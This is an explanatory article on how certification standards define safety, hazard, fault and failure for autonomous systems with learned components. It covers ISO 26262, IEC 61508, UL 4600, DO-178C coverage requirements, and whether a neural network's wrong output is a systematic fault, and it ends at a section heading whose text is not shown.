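# Safety terminology and certification for learning-enabled autonomous systems

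## What do safety, hazard, fault and failure mean in certification?

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets a fixed set of requirements. Airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft without it, and most countries apply some version of it to cars, trains, medical devices and industrial machinery. The engineers who wrote the requirements were mostly thinking of systems whose behaviour people specify in advance. Many newer vehicles, aircraft and robots are different because they contain at least one learning-enabled component, a part whose function comes wholly or partly from data. Such a machine is a learning-enabled autonomous system if it acts without continuous human control. Whether an authority can certify one depends first on what "safety", "hazard", "fault" and "failure" mean, and industries defined these words differently long before machine learning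 was used to drive cars.

Who makes the decision also varies. In civil aviation it is a government authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, whose staff examine the design before the aircraft enters service. Carmakers in Europe need type approval, an official finding that a vehicle model meets the applicable regulations, many of which come from the United Nations. In the United States carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, acts afterwards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives its grounds for enforcement as non-compliance or a defect that poses "an unreasonable risk to safety". For automated vehicles in Britain, the Law Commission proposed two routes in 2022: type approval under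 the international rules, or assurance of an equivalent level of safety (summarised by Koopman and Widen in the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal's 2024 Winter Issue). Private bodies certify industrial control equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standard in that field, IEC 61508, but issues no certificates itself, according to the foreword to the standard's definitions volume (*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2010).

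Assurance is different from certification. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for engineers who work on autonomous systems, defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property". Developers build that confidence through tests, analysis and argument. An authority may then decide that it is sufficient to certify the product, though there may be no such authority. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats evidence of compliance as necessary everywhere, but formal certification as mandatory only in some sectors and jurisdictions.

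Much of the evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system complies with its specification, while validation, in the York glossary, means checking that the specification itself is correct. Suppose a specification gives a brake controller 50 milliseconds to respond, but the vehicle needs a response within 20. A controller that responds in 40 milliseconds passes verification, and validation should catch the error in the specification. The National Academies committee describes validation slightly differently, as checking whether developers built the right system for its safety purpose, which focuses more on the finished product than on the specification.

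Either way there has to be a specification, and learned components differ from other software here because no programmer writes their rules. In supervised learning, people collect examples and label them. For a camera system, someone draws a box around each car or pedestrian in each image and names its contents. A training program then runs a model on the images, usually a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers. The program measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this many thousands of times. Reinforcement learning needs no labels. The model tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results, and the training program adjusts it towards the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. A drone controller might earn a point for each second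 of level flight. In both methods the developers choose the data or the reward, and the behaviour follows from that choice. The National Academies committee concludes that data in effect specify correct functioning for such a component, and that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs.

### How a fault becomes a failure

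*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms that much later work on computer failures uses. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can stay dormant for years, until some input or condition makes it produce an error.

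Suppose a programmer stores a car's speed, in whole kilometres per hour, in a variable that can only hold values from −128 to 127. That choice is the fault, and it stays dormant at town speeds. When the car reaches 130 on a motorway, the variable wraps round to −126. This wrong value is the error. It may have no effect, because the driver may slow down before any other part of the software reads it. But if the braking function reads it first, the function may compute that the car is rolling backwards and release the brakes while the driver is pressing the pedal. The failure is that the car no longer brakes correctly.

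The chain from fault to error to failure repeats at every level of the system. To the brake controller, the speed module has failed and its wrong output is an external fault, while to the traffic behind, the whole car has failed. Laprie names the links in his slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*: activation leads from fault to error, propagation from error to failure, and causation from one system's failure to the next system's fault.

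Avižienis and colleagues define failure relative to a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than the written description of that function. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, and the failure then exposes a fault in the specification. They accept that, under this definition, people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences and may disagree about whether it was a failure.

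Some authors use these terms differently. Ladkin's *Definitions and Terminology* defines a fault as something in the causal history of a failure that engineers "or other specified persons" regard as anomalous or out of specification, so his definition also depends on judgement. He uses "error" in a quite different sense, to mean a mismatch that belongs to a particular stage of the work, such as a design that does not fulfil its requirements. Avižienis and colleagues call that kind of flaw a fault. Two safety engineers can therefore agree about what happened to the speed variable but use different terms to report it.

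Certification also depends on how a fault arises. Hardware wears out, overheats and is hit by radiation. The resulting failures are random. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but records from many parts give a usable failure rate. A systematic fault is a defect in specification, design or implementation, and it produces an error whenever its triggering conditions occur. The speed variable is a systematic fault, because every car with that software will store −126 at 130 km/h, however old the car is. A stray particle that flipped the leading bit of the same variable at 2 km/h would also leave −126 in memory, but that error would need an entirely different remedy.

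Two identical computers protect well against random hardware faults because they seldom break at the same moment. They don't protect against the speed variable fault, because both compute −126. For faults that are activated this reliably, Avižienis and colleagues call for channels that separate teams design and implement differently.

The distinction also limits the numbers anyone can attach to a failure. Under IEC 61508, the lowest dangerous-failure rate that a developer may set as a target for a single complex safety system in continuous use is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in roughly 114,000 years. For a system that acts only on rare demand, the lowest target is a 10⁻⁵ probability of dangerous failure per demand. Hardware records can support part of such a figure. For systematic failures, IEC concedes that the probability "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets the developer claim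 the target if the work has met all the standard's requirements. How demanding those requirements are depends on an assurance level, a grade that reflects how bad a failure would be.

Systematic faults in large software can look random. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults left in such software need a rare combination of internal state and input to activate them, so engineers often cannot reproduce the failure. They group these faults with transient hardware faults under the label "intermittent". The software faults are still systematic, so a failure rate measured in one setting may not hold in another where the rare combination is common.

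### Safety, reliability and security

The chain from fault to failure is defined without reference to harm, and many failures are trivial. Avižienis and colleagues treat safety as one of several attributes of a dependable system and define it as the "absence of catastrophic consequences" for users and the environment. Reliability is continuity of correct service. A car that often won't start is unreliable, but it is safe while parked. A car that always brakes as specified may be very reliable and still be unsafe because the specified stopping distance is too long. Safety and reliability can conflict, since the safest thing a system can do is often to shut down.

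Security concerns unauthorised access to a system or interference with it, so it involves an adversary. It overlaps with safety, because an intruder can cause a crash, but standards committees tend to treat the two separately. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope of the draft revision of IEC 61508 excludes precautions against unauthorised people who might damage a safety system.

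### Safety as acceptable risk

Product standards define safety through risk, following *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Some risk always remains. Guide 51 describes it as a misunderstanding to equate "safe" with protection from all hazards, and therefore recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

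The word "combines" does not specify how to calculate risk. In the University of York glossary, risk is severity multiplied by probability. Ladkin returns to the 1711 definition by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, in which risk is an expected value. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, … and severities s₁, s₂, …, the risk is R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …, summed over every outcome. Ladkin adds that the definition does not require converting harms to a common unit, so a risk may be a list with separate entries for money, human deaths and destroyed ecosystems.

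ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, narrows the Guide 51 scheme in two places. Koopman and Widen lay out its definitions as a stack:

- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.
- Unreasonable risk is risk that counts as "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".
- Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, as in Guide 51.
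- Harm is physical injury or damage to the health of persons, and nothing else.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the item, meaning the vehicle system under analysis.
- Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or behaviour that is unintended "with respect to its design intent".

The standard's concepts of malfunction, hazard and risk all depend on design intent. If the item does what its designers intended, there is no malfunction, and therefore no hazard and no risk of the kind the standard addresses. Koopman and Widen point out the implicit assumption that a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. This is reasonable for a brake controller, which has a short and well-understood job. Designers would have to do much more to satisfy this assumption for a vehicle that has to cope with whatever it meets on a public road. ISO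 21448, a companion standard, ties hazards to the vehicle's hazardous behaviour instead of to malfunction.

A note to ISO's definition of hazard, which the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces, restricts the narrow sense to the ISO 26262 series and gives "potential source of harm" as the more general meaning. The scope statement of the vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles*, applies the same limit to fire, smoke, electric shock and toxicity, which it covers only if malfunctioning electronics directly cause them. The standard therefore covers a battery fire caused by a defective charging controller, but another standard has to cover a fire caused by a collision crushing the battery.

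IEC 61508 defines harm and hazard as broadly as Guide 51 does. Harm includes damage to property and the environment, and a hazard needs no malfunction; IEC's examples are fire, explosion and the release of a toxic substance. The standard is narrower in its use of the term functional safety, which is the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems and other protective measures working correctly. For example, an industrial press with an exposed blade is a hazard whether or not its electronics work, while functional safety concerns whether the light curtain in front of it stops the blade in time.

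Machine designers work from ISO 12100. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) restate its account of how hazards lead to harm in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, which describes their safety check for robots that take commands in ordinary language. A hazard, such as a hot surface or a sharp edge, creates a hazardous situation when a person comes within its reach, and harm may follow. A hazard does not require a fault, since a hot surface can burn someone even when nothing is broken. Although the standard treats hazards broadly, its draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), does not cover risks to domestic animals, property or the environment.

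UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss" instead of "harm". As Koopman and Widen summarise it, a loss is any substantive adverse outcome, from damaged property or a dead animal up to human death. The system is safe if the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable for the item as a whole. What counts as acceptable is defined in the safety case, which is the developer's structured argument with its supporting evidence.

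Aviation safety analysis uses a different unit, the failure condition. AMC 25.1309, the guidance that accompanies the European rules for large aeroplanes, defines it as a condition that affects the aeroplane or its occupants and to which one or more failures or errors contribute, taking account of the phase of flight, bad weather and outside events. A heavier crew workload or a smaller safety margin counts as an effect even if nobody is hurt. Analysts grade effects by severity, and "hazardous" is the grade below "catastrophic". Errors include mistakes in requirements and design, so the definition covers much more than broken parts, but a failure or error must still have contributed to the condition.

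| Standard or field | What counts as harm | Does a hazard require a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Injury or damage to people's health | Yes |
| IEC 61508 | Damage to people's health, property or the environment | No |
| ISO 12100 | Injury or damage to people's health; animals, property and the environment are out of scope | No |
| UL 4600 | Any substantive loss, including to animals, property and the environment | No; risk attaches to loss events, whatever their cause |
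| Aviation (failure condition) | Effects on the aeroplane and its occupants, including lost safety margin and crew workload | Yes, or a human error, including one in requirements or design |

### One system under two standards

These disagreements arise even without learning. An automated truck with ordinary hand-written software could back into an empty parked car because its design leaves a blind spot behind the rear axle, even though every part works as designed. On the usual reading of ISO 26262, there was no hazard, because nothing malfunctioned, and no harm, because nobody was hurt. Under IEC 61508, the damage to the car is harm. Under UL 4600, it is a loss and counts towards the truck's overall risk. If a pedestrian had been there instead of the parked car, the moving truck would be a hazard under ISO 12100, but there would still be no hazard under ISO 26262.

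A developer may well have to satisfy two of these standards at once. A truck that loads itself in a factory yard and then drives on public roads is both a machine and a road vehicle, and a robotaxi company may want to claim both ISO 26262 and UL 4600. When one standard defines hazard more widely than the other, a single list of hazards can serve both only if the developer compiles it under the wider definition and then marks the entries that also meet the narrower one. A list that started from malfunctions would omit the blind spot. In some pairs neither definition contains the other, so the developer needs to combine the two lists. For example, an overworked flight crew is a failure condition in aviation but is not harm under IEC 61508. Damage to a building on the ground is harm under IEC 61508 but is not, by itself, an effect on the aeroplane or its occupants.

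The standards also differ on whether to add up the risk from separate hazards. Koopman and Widen report that the car industry tends to take hazards one at a time and reduce each until its risk is no longer unreasonable, and that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require developers to calculate the net risk of the whole system. UL 4600 strongly recommends calculating it. Suppose a vehicle has 40 unrelated hazards, and its developer reduces each to one serious injury per 100 million hours of driving. Each hazard might pass on its own, but together they cause one serious injury every 2.5 million hours. An assessor who looks at the total may therefore reject a vehicle that an assessor who goes hazard by hazard would accept. The two assessors would also use different thresholds for acceptable risk. ISO 26262 refers to the moral concepts of society, while UL 4600 leaves the threshold to the safety case,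 and so initially to the people who write it.

There is a reasonable case for this variety. ISO/IEC Guide 51 recommends that each specialised standard keep to specific aspects and refer to broader standards for everything else. Experts on car electronics, for example, are poorly placed to write rules on toxic smoke. On this view, ISO 26262 covers one part of the problem and does not contradict the standards that cover the rest. The argument holds only if somebody checks that the standards together cover the whole vehicle, and if readers remember that "safe" in a certificate refers to only one part of the problem.

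A single definition of "hazard" would be hard to write. The York glossary defines a hazard as a condition of a system that can develop into an accident through normal events and actions. This makes it a state of the system rather than a source of harm, such as a hot surface. Ladkin considers a similar variant, in which a hazard is anything about the system that would be enough to cause an accident given some plausible state of the environment. He notes that, without further refinement, this would make every routine airline flight a hazard, because the aircraft could always fly into a storm. The University of York team settled for default definitions and lets domain-specific guidance redefine "hazard" where necessary, so that the differences are at least documented.

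The committees are now revising ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. The third edition of the ISO 26262 vocabulary was still a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO's entry for *Road vehicles*. The third edition of IEC 61508 had reached the final approval stage by June 2026, according to IEC's listing, and its expected publication date is early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The draft put to a vote in February 2025, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for classes of artificial intelligence software. According to BSI, the new edition applies on its own to one of these classes, and to a second only with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

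## What does conventional software certification assume?

Aviation has one of the most detailed procedures for approving software, and the procedures for cars, trains and industrial equipment share many of its steps. The aviation procedure starts long before anyone writes code. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that the certification authority consults the manufacturer and establishes a certification basis, the regulations and any special conditions that apply to the aircraft. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, its plan for satisfying them. For software, the plan is usually to follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011 and that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C.

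### From hazard to assurance level

Before considering software, engineers list what the aircraft has to do, divide each function into smaller ones, and work out what would happen if one of them stopped or went wrong. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) places this functional hazard assessment before any decision about system architecture. Ground spoilers, for example, are panels that rise from the wing after touchdown and press the aircraft onto its wheels. The aircraft needs more runway if they stay down, but it may crash if they rise during the approach, so engineers grade the unintended action as more severe.

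The grade determines the assurance level and how improbable the failure condition must be. The probabilities below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ | A |
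| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours. If one catastrophic failure condition has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it is expected to occur 0.06 times over the life of the whole fleet. The FAA also requires that no single failure be enough to cause a catastrophe.

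DO-178C requires more work at higher levels. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software verification tools, counts 71 objectives for level A, 69 for level B and 62 for level C. Someone other than the author has to do the checking for 33 objectives at level A and 8 at level C.

### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

Rapita Systems also prints a failure rate beside each level, with 10⁻⁹ next to level A. According to DO-178C, a level does not imply any failure rate for the software, so level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The rate applies to the failure condition, to which hardware, software and outside events may all contribute.

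The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which the 2024 guidance replaced, generally excluded software from its probability methods because "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after testing. Exhaustive testing would show whether a very simple device has any errors left, but a function with just two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, which would take almost 600,000 years to test at a million per second.

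For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The assurance level indicates how rigorous this work had to be, but no one can use it to calculate how many errors were missed.

### From requirements to code and back

For the spoilers, one system requirement might be that the panels extend only on the ground. The software team turns this into a more exact requirement, such as commanding the panels to extend when the wheels carry weight and the throttles are at idle. Designers then write low-level requirements, which settle details such as how often the program reads each sensor and what it does if two sensors disagree. Programmers should be able to write the code from these requirements without making further decisions about its behaviour.

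At each step the developer records which higher-level item each lower-level item comes from. This traceability lets engineers find requirements that no code implements, as well as code that no requirement calls for, which could do something in flight that nobody has assessed. Some low-level requirements have no parent requirement because they follow from a design decision, such as the choice of a memory chip, and the safety engineers have to review those separately.

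Testers write their tests from the requirements and not from the code, so that they don't copy the programmer's misreadings. Tests written this way can all pass while part of the program never runs. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise, and DO-178C sets a stricter measure at each level from C to A. At level C every statement has to run at least once. At level B every decision also has to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must demonstrate that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The spoiler decision has two conditions, which give four possible tests:

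| Test | Weight on wheels | Throttles at idle | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | No |

Test 1 runs the command to extend, so it is enough for statement coverage. Tests 1 and 4 together are enough for decision coverage. But if the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and", both tests would still give the same results, and the finished aircraft's spoilers could rise in flight whenever the pilot closed the throttles.

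MC/DC needs tests 1, 2 and 3. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the throttles, tests 1 and 3 differ only in the weight on the wheels, and the outcome changes in both pairs. The faulty program would extend the spoilers in tests 2 and 3, which exposes the error. With "or" in the code, MC/DC would need tests 2, 3 and 4, which still include the two that expose the error. A decision with ten conditions needs as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

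If the tests leave some code uncovered, the developer has to find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose and need to be removed. Full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct, because a wrong requirement leads to wrong code and to tests that the wrong code passes.

### The driver in the road-vehicle level

Carmakers grade rigour in a similar way. ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), A to D, but here D is the most demanding. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Delseny and colleagues describe much the same software process, with layers of requirements, traceability and several levels of test. The main difference is in how engineers choose the level. They rate each hazardous event on three scales:

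- Severity is how badly people could be hurt.
- Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter.
- Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

Suppose a lane-keeping function malfunctions on a motorway and slowly pulls the car towards the next lane. Severity gets the top rating (S3) because the injuries could be fatal, and exposure gets the top rating (E4) because motorway driving is common. If at least 99 per cent of drivers would steer back in time, controllability is C1 and the malfunction requires ASIL B. If the car has no driver, controllability becomes C3, the rating for events that fewer than 90 per cent of people could avoid, and the same malfunction requires ASIL D.

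The standard counts passengers and people near the vehicle as well as drivers, so a pedestrian who can step aside may improve the rating, though this helps little on a motorway. Developers of a driverless car can rate every event C3, which is cautious and simple, but then controllability no longer distinguishes between hazards, and many more functions need the top levels. A driverless car also lacks the independent correction a human driver provides, because a driver's eyes and hands are separate from the electronics that malfunctioned. The correction has to come from other software, which may use the same cameras.

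Aviation has no controllability factor, but it allows similar credit for the crew's response to a failure. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of crew error. If the crew can recognise a failure and responding would not overload them, analysts may assume that they respond successfully. Designers of an aircraft without a pilot could not claim this credit.

### Testing the assumptions against a neural network

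These procedures assume that people can specify the behaviour in advance, that each element of the design has a stated reason, that a reviewer can understand the design, and that code coverage is informative about the code's behaviour. One response to learned components is to keep them out of critical functions. According to Delseny and colleagues, the European railway standard EN 50128 does this by accepting artificial intelligence for jobs such as fault prediction, but only at the lowest integrity level.

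In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021) report in *EUROCAE WG114* that it had more than 500 members, including regulators, manufacturers and airlines. In April 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which examines whether current aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning development. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the committee concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

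**Specification.** People often turn to machine learning because they can't write the specification. In Gabreau and colleagues' example of pedestrian detection, a team can require a camera system to find 99.9 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, so the assumption that requirements can be specified holds at the top level. It fails further down, because someone would have to define which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian, including one in a wheelchair or half hidden by a bus. The training data take the place of that definition. But if the data are the specification, nobody can call the data wrong, so the team still needs an independent statement of what the system is for.

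Some networks have a much better specification. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to replace a slow calculation that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed on a means of compliance for it at level D. In a case like this, testers can find the right answer for any input by running the original calculation.

Conventional certification assumes that designers can explain how they derived each lower-level requirement from the one above, as they normally can. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, concentrates on this traceability. With a learned component, in the FAA's words, "those links are broken", because the lowest-level requirements are the network itself, with perhaps thousands of weights (its adjustable numbers). If an assessor asks why one weight is 0.37 and not 0.41, the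 designer can answer only that training arrived at that value while reducing the error on the examples.

Engineers can still trace every line of code, but only up to the definition of the network. They also lose their usual way of finding functions that nobody requested, because they generally cannot assign a weight to a single function. The FAA calls the absence of unacceptable extra behaviour "innocuity", and considers innocuity the largest challenge for artificial intelligence.

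*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, contrasts conventional design, "done by humans for humans", with models that people cannot directly understand. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A programmer who wrote "if there is snow, answer bear" would have to defend that line in a review, but a neural network has no such line for the reviewer to question. Failure analysis becomes harder for the same reason. Engineers normally list the ways each part can go wrong and trace the effects, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour of a learned component.

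Conventional review depends on somebody understanding each part of a system. Nobody has to understand all of it, and the FAA describes modern aircraft as far too complex for one person to read and recall every aspect of the design. This approach is hard to apply to a large neural network, which seldom divides into parts that people can review separately.

The assumption about code coverage fails most clearly. The program that runs a network may be only a few hundred lines long, mostly loops that multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. Many networks also use one simple decision throughout, which replaces a sum with zero if it is negative. A single image produces thousands of sums, some positive and some negative, so it tests both outcomes of that decision. The decision has only one condition, so MC/DC is complete too. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore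 give 100 per cent coverage. The tester has then exercised all the code but knows only what the network does with one image. Its behaviour on other images depends on the weights, which the coverage tool treats as data. Measures that count neurons instead of lines have other problems.

Much of the conventional method still applies. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for components that stop learning before they enter service, since the rules require a system to perform its intended function safely and don't prescribe how. It treats the trained network as a mathematical function that needs new assurance methods, while the software and hardware that calculate the function can go through the conventional process. Hazard assessment and assurance levels carry over as a starting point. There is also a partial precedent for behaviour that comes from data. According to the FAA,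 the latest standards for aircraft collision avoidance replaced hand-designed scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning.

The statement of concerns also covers gaps beyond the four assumptions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, these include whether there is enough good training data and how conventional systems should handle the output of a component whose accuracy engineers know only as a statistic. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, likewise recommends new standards specific to artificial intelligence. The joint committee's standard, ED-324, is still a draft.

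### Is learned software non-deterministic?

Another common argument is that learned software doesn't fit the conventional process because it is non-deterministic. The joint committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, says that artificial intelligence, unlike other avionics software, has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Delseny and colleagues call machine learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", meaning that they involve chance. The FAA roadmap describes trained components as fixed and deterministic, but elsewhere refers to the stochastic nature of AI. Much of the confusion comes from treating training and the trained network as the same thing.

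Training typically starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that disagree on some inputs. Developers can freeze the weights when training ends. The network is then a fixed calculation, and the same image will normally give the same output.

A trained model can sometimes give different outputs for the same input. Computers round their results, so the order of a sum can matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 from left to right, but 0 if the processor combines the last two numbers first. A graphics processor that divides a sum among many cores may combine them in a different order on each run. Some models also draw random numbers, as chatbots do to vary their answers, and a component that keeps learning in service can change from one flight to the next. Developers of a certified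 system can prevent these variations by fixing the order of calculation, removing the random draws and freezing the weights.

For a frozen network, the uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive, because the network gives the same output whenever it processes the same input. If it misclassifies 1 per cent of its test images, it misclassifies those same images every time, rather than having a 1 per cent chance of error on each image. Testers therefore learn nothing more by running one image a thousand times.

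The 1 per cent error rate also depends on the mix of images. If the network is wrong on 0.5 per cent of daytime images and 5.5 per cent of night images, and a tenth of the test images were taken at night, the overall error is 1 per cent. A customer who drives at night half the time will get an error of 3 per cent from the same network.

Conventional software is deterministic in the same sense, and its failures also depend on the inputs it receives. But engineers can read the spoiler code and work out how it will handle an untried combination of inputs. For a network, they have to assume a kind of smoothness, which the National Academies committee describes informally as the idea that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Bezzecchi and colleagues are more confident, and call the outputs of learned systems "neither random nor unpredictable" because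 similar inputs get consistent responses. They are right that the outputs aren't random, but their claim about predictability is harder to support, since researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world using only stickers.

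## Is a learned component's wrong output a fault?

When a sticker causes a network to miss a stop sign, the output is clearly wrong, but it is much less clear that any part of the network is defective. Suppose a classifier must label at least 99 per cent of road signs correctly, and in testing it labels 9,920 out of 10,000 correctly. It meets the requirement despite the 80 wrong labels, and a programmer who searches the code will find no defective line.

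The question is difficult partly because "error" has two definitions. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) defines a learned component's error as the gap between its output and a reference value. The reference value is the correct answer (ground truth) if someone has supplied one, and otherwise the best value according to the function that the training program was optimising. Avižienis and colleagues define an error as a departure from the state that the system is required to be in. A gap is an error under both definitions only when it is larger than the requirements allow.

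Each of the 80 wrong labels is an error against ground truth, but the requirement applies to the whole set of images, so no individual label violates it. If the testers had found 120 wrong labels, the classifier would have failed, but nobody could have said which 20 put it over the limit of 100.

Requirements for real components have the same structure. In a worked example from *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a camera component must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in 5.8 seconds, so a camera that takes 30 frames a second would record about 170 frames, and the component could miss the sign in eight of them. This does no harm if the misses are scattered, because a separate decision component combines many frames before the car acts.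 But a component would also reach 95 per cent overall if, out of every 20 signs, it detected 19 in all their frames and never detected the other one. Hawkins works from the number of detections the vehicle needs for each sign, so he presumably means the figure to apply to each sign separately.

### Where would the fault be?

Some wrong outputs come from ordinary software faults. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) mentions a coding error that caused uncontrolled acceleration by producing "not a number", the value a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result. It is harder to decide whether a wrong output is a fault when the code runs exactly as its programmers intended.

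*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) attributes faults in such systems to flawed algorithms, poor model design or low-quality data. If a classifier overlooks a stop sign half covered in snow, an engineer could find something to blame in at least six places:

- **Data.** The training images included hardly any snow-covered signs.
- **Labels.** The people who labelled the images skipped signs that they could not read in full.
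- **Objective.** The training program counted every mistake equally, so missing a stop sign cost no more than missing a parking sign.
- **Architecture.** The network shrinks each image before processing it, which reduces the visible part of the sign to a few pixels.
- **Weights.** These particular numbers produced the wrong answer, and others would have produced the right one.
- **Specification.** Nobody wrote down whether the classifier had to cope with snow.

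Changing any one of these might have prevented the mistake, so each is arguably its cause. That is nearly enough to meet Avižienis and colleagues' definition of a fault, but Ladkin's definition also requires engineers to regard the cause as anomalous. The labels would meet Ladkin's definition if the instructions had told people to mark partly hidden signs. The weights are a weaker candidate because the training program was supposed to produce them from those images, and adjusting them to correct the output for this image may make the outputs for others wrong.

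A learned component may also produce a wrong output when nothing is anomalous. Smith and colleagues trace error in supervised learning to the assumptions built into the model, the type and quantity of data, and noise. Careful work reduces all three but seldom removes them. Engineers therefore disagree about what to call the errors that remain.

### The case for calling it a systematic fault

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), repeats the definition of systematic failure from IEC 61508. Such a failure is deterministically linked to a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. A frozen network fits this definition well, because it repeats its mistakes in every car that uses it. If it misses a snow-covered sign, somebody has to retrain it or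 restrict where the car drives to eliminate the failure.

There is also a practical argument for calling a wrong output a fault, because engineers normally have to record a fault, look for its cause and decide whether to correct it. Without that obligation, engineers can treat a 99 per cent requirement as permission to ignore the last 1 per cent. ISO/IEC extends the existing measures against systematic failures to cover artificial intelligence and describes models as "incorrect" if their training data omit important cases.

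The draft aviation standard ED-324 is close to this position. According to slides that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025, a deployed model is software and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". Only the hardware that runs it fails at random. A correct model may still have open problem reports, which record known shortcomings that remain when the authority approves the product.

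The committee treats the model as ordinary software, with no failure rate of its own, but it doesn't treat every wrong output as proof of a fault. The same slides describe safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at thresholds and "error acceptance", so a classifier with 80 wrong labels could count as correct.

If every wrong output revealed a fault, every classifier with a difficult job would be faulty, and the word would no longer separate careful development from careless development. People want the car to recognise every stop sign, so a missed sign can be a failure on Avižienis and colleagues' definition even when the specification tolerates it. But placing the fault in the specification doesn't help much, because no classifier would pass if the developer raised the required recognition rate from 99 per cent to 100.

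### The case for giving it a probability

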